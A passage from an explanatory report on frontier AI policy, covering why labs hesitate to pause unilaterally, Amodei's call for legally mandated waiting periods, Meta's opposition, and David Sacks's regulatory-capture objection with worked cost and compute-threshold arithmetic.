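A company can sincerely want to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone. If Lifland's estimate held for a single company, waiting 60 to 90 days would set it back about two months. Because American developers are so close together, it could lose most of its lead. If they all waited, their order would not necessarily change. OpenAI made the same argument when it said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

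The companies cannot safely settle this among themselves, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. In November he went further, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He would combine slower progress at home with tighter controls on exports to China. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead allows, so it would probably require an international agreement.

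A firm also risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass, and President Trump had promised two months earlier not to limit AI development. Its actions are better evidence of commitment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its systems for detecting misuse. But its 14-day wait is far shorter than the one it wants Congress to require, and Amodei described such steps as experiments. Support for a specific bill, with penalties, would be a stronger sign of commitment.

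Meta has not joined these requests. Pielemeier and colleagues report that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and warns that the United States could lose its lead through a delay of even a month. He would instead give the government partly trained models and help from technical staff during training. Officials would see a model earlier than under most other plans but would have no power to stop it.

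### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He reasoned that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). He said the plan would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

The arithmetic behind the complaint is sound. Suppose tests, audits and embedded evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year. A company that earns $20 billion would spend 0.25% of its revenue on them, while one that earns $100 million would spend half. A rule requiring them would drive small competitors out even if nobody intended it to.

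The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The state laws' $500 million revenue threshold has a similar effect, but a company just above it would still pay 10% of its revenue in this example. Fees that rise with revenue would reduce that burden, as would public funding for the testers.

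A threshold based on computing power needs regular revision. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years, and a fixed threshold will gradually cover companies that are far from the frontier.

The accusation of regulatory capture is weakest against the waiting period. The wait would apply only to a model with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that was catching up might not have to wait at all if the law compared its new model with the best in the industry. If the law instead compared the model with the company's own previous one, the rule would slow challengers as much as leaders. Anthropic would also have to wait at least four times as long as it now does voluntarily, whereas the DNA suppliers that asked for compulsory screening were already paying to screen.

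Size thresholds can miss smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that these also worry safety advocates, especially models that anyone can download and modify. A law could bind the developer of an original model and exempt the thousands of businesses that adapt it for ordinary work. This would meet most of Sacks's objection, but it would not stop somebody from downloading a model and removing its safeguards.
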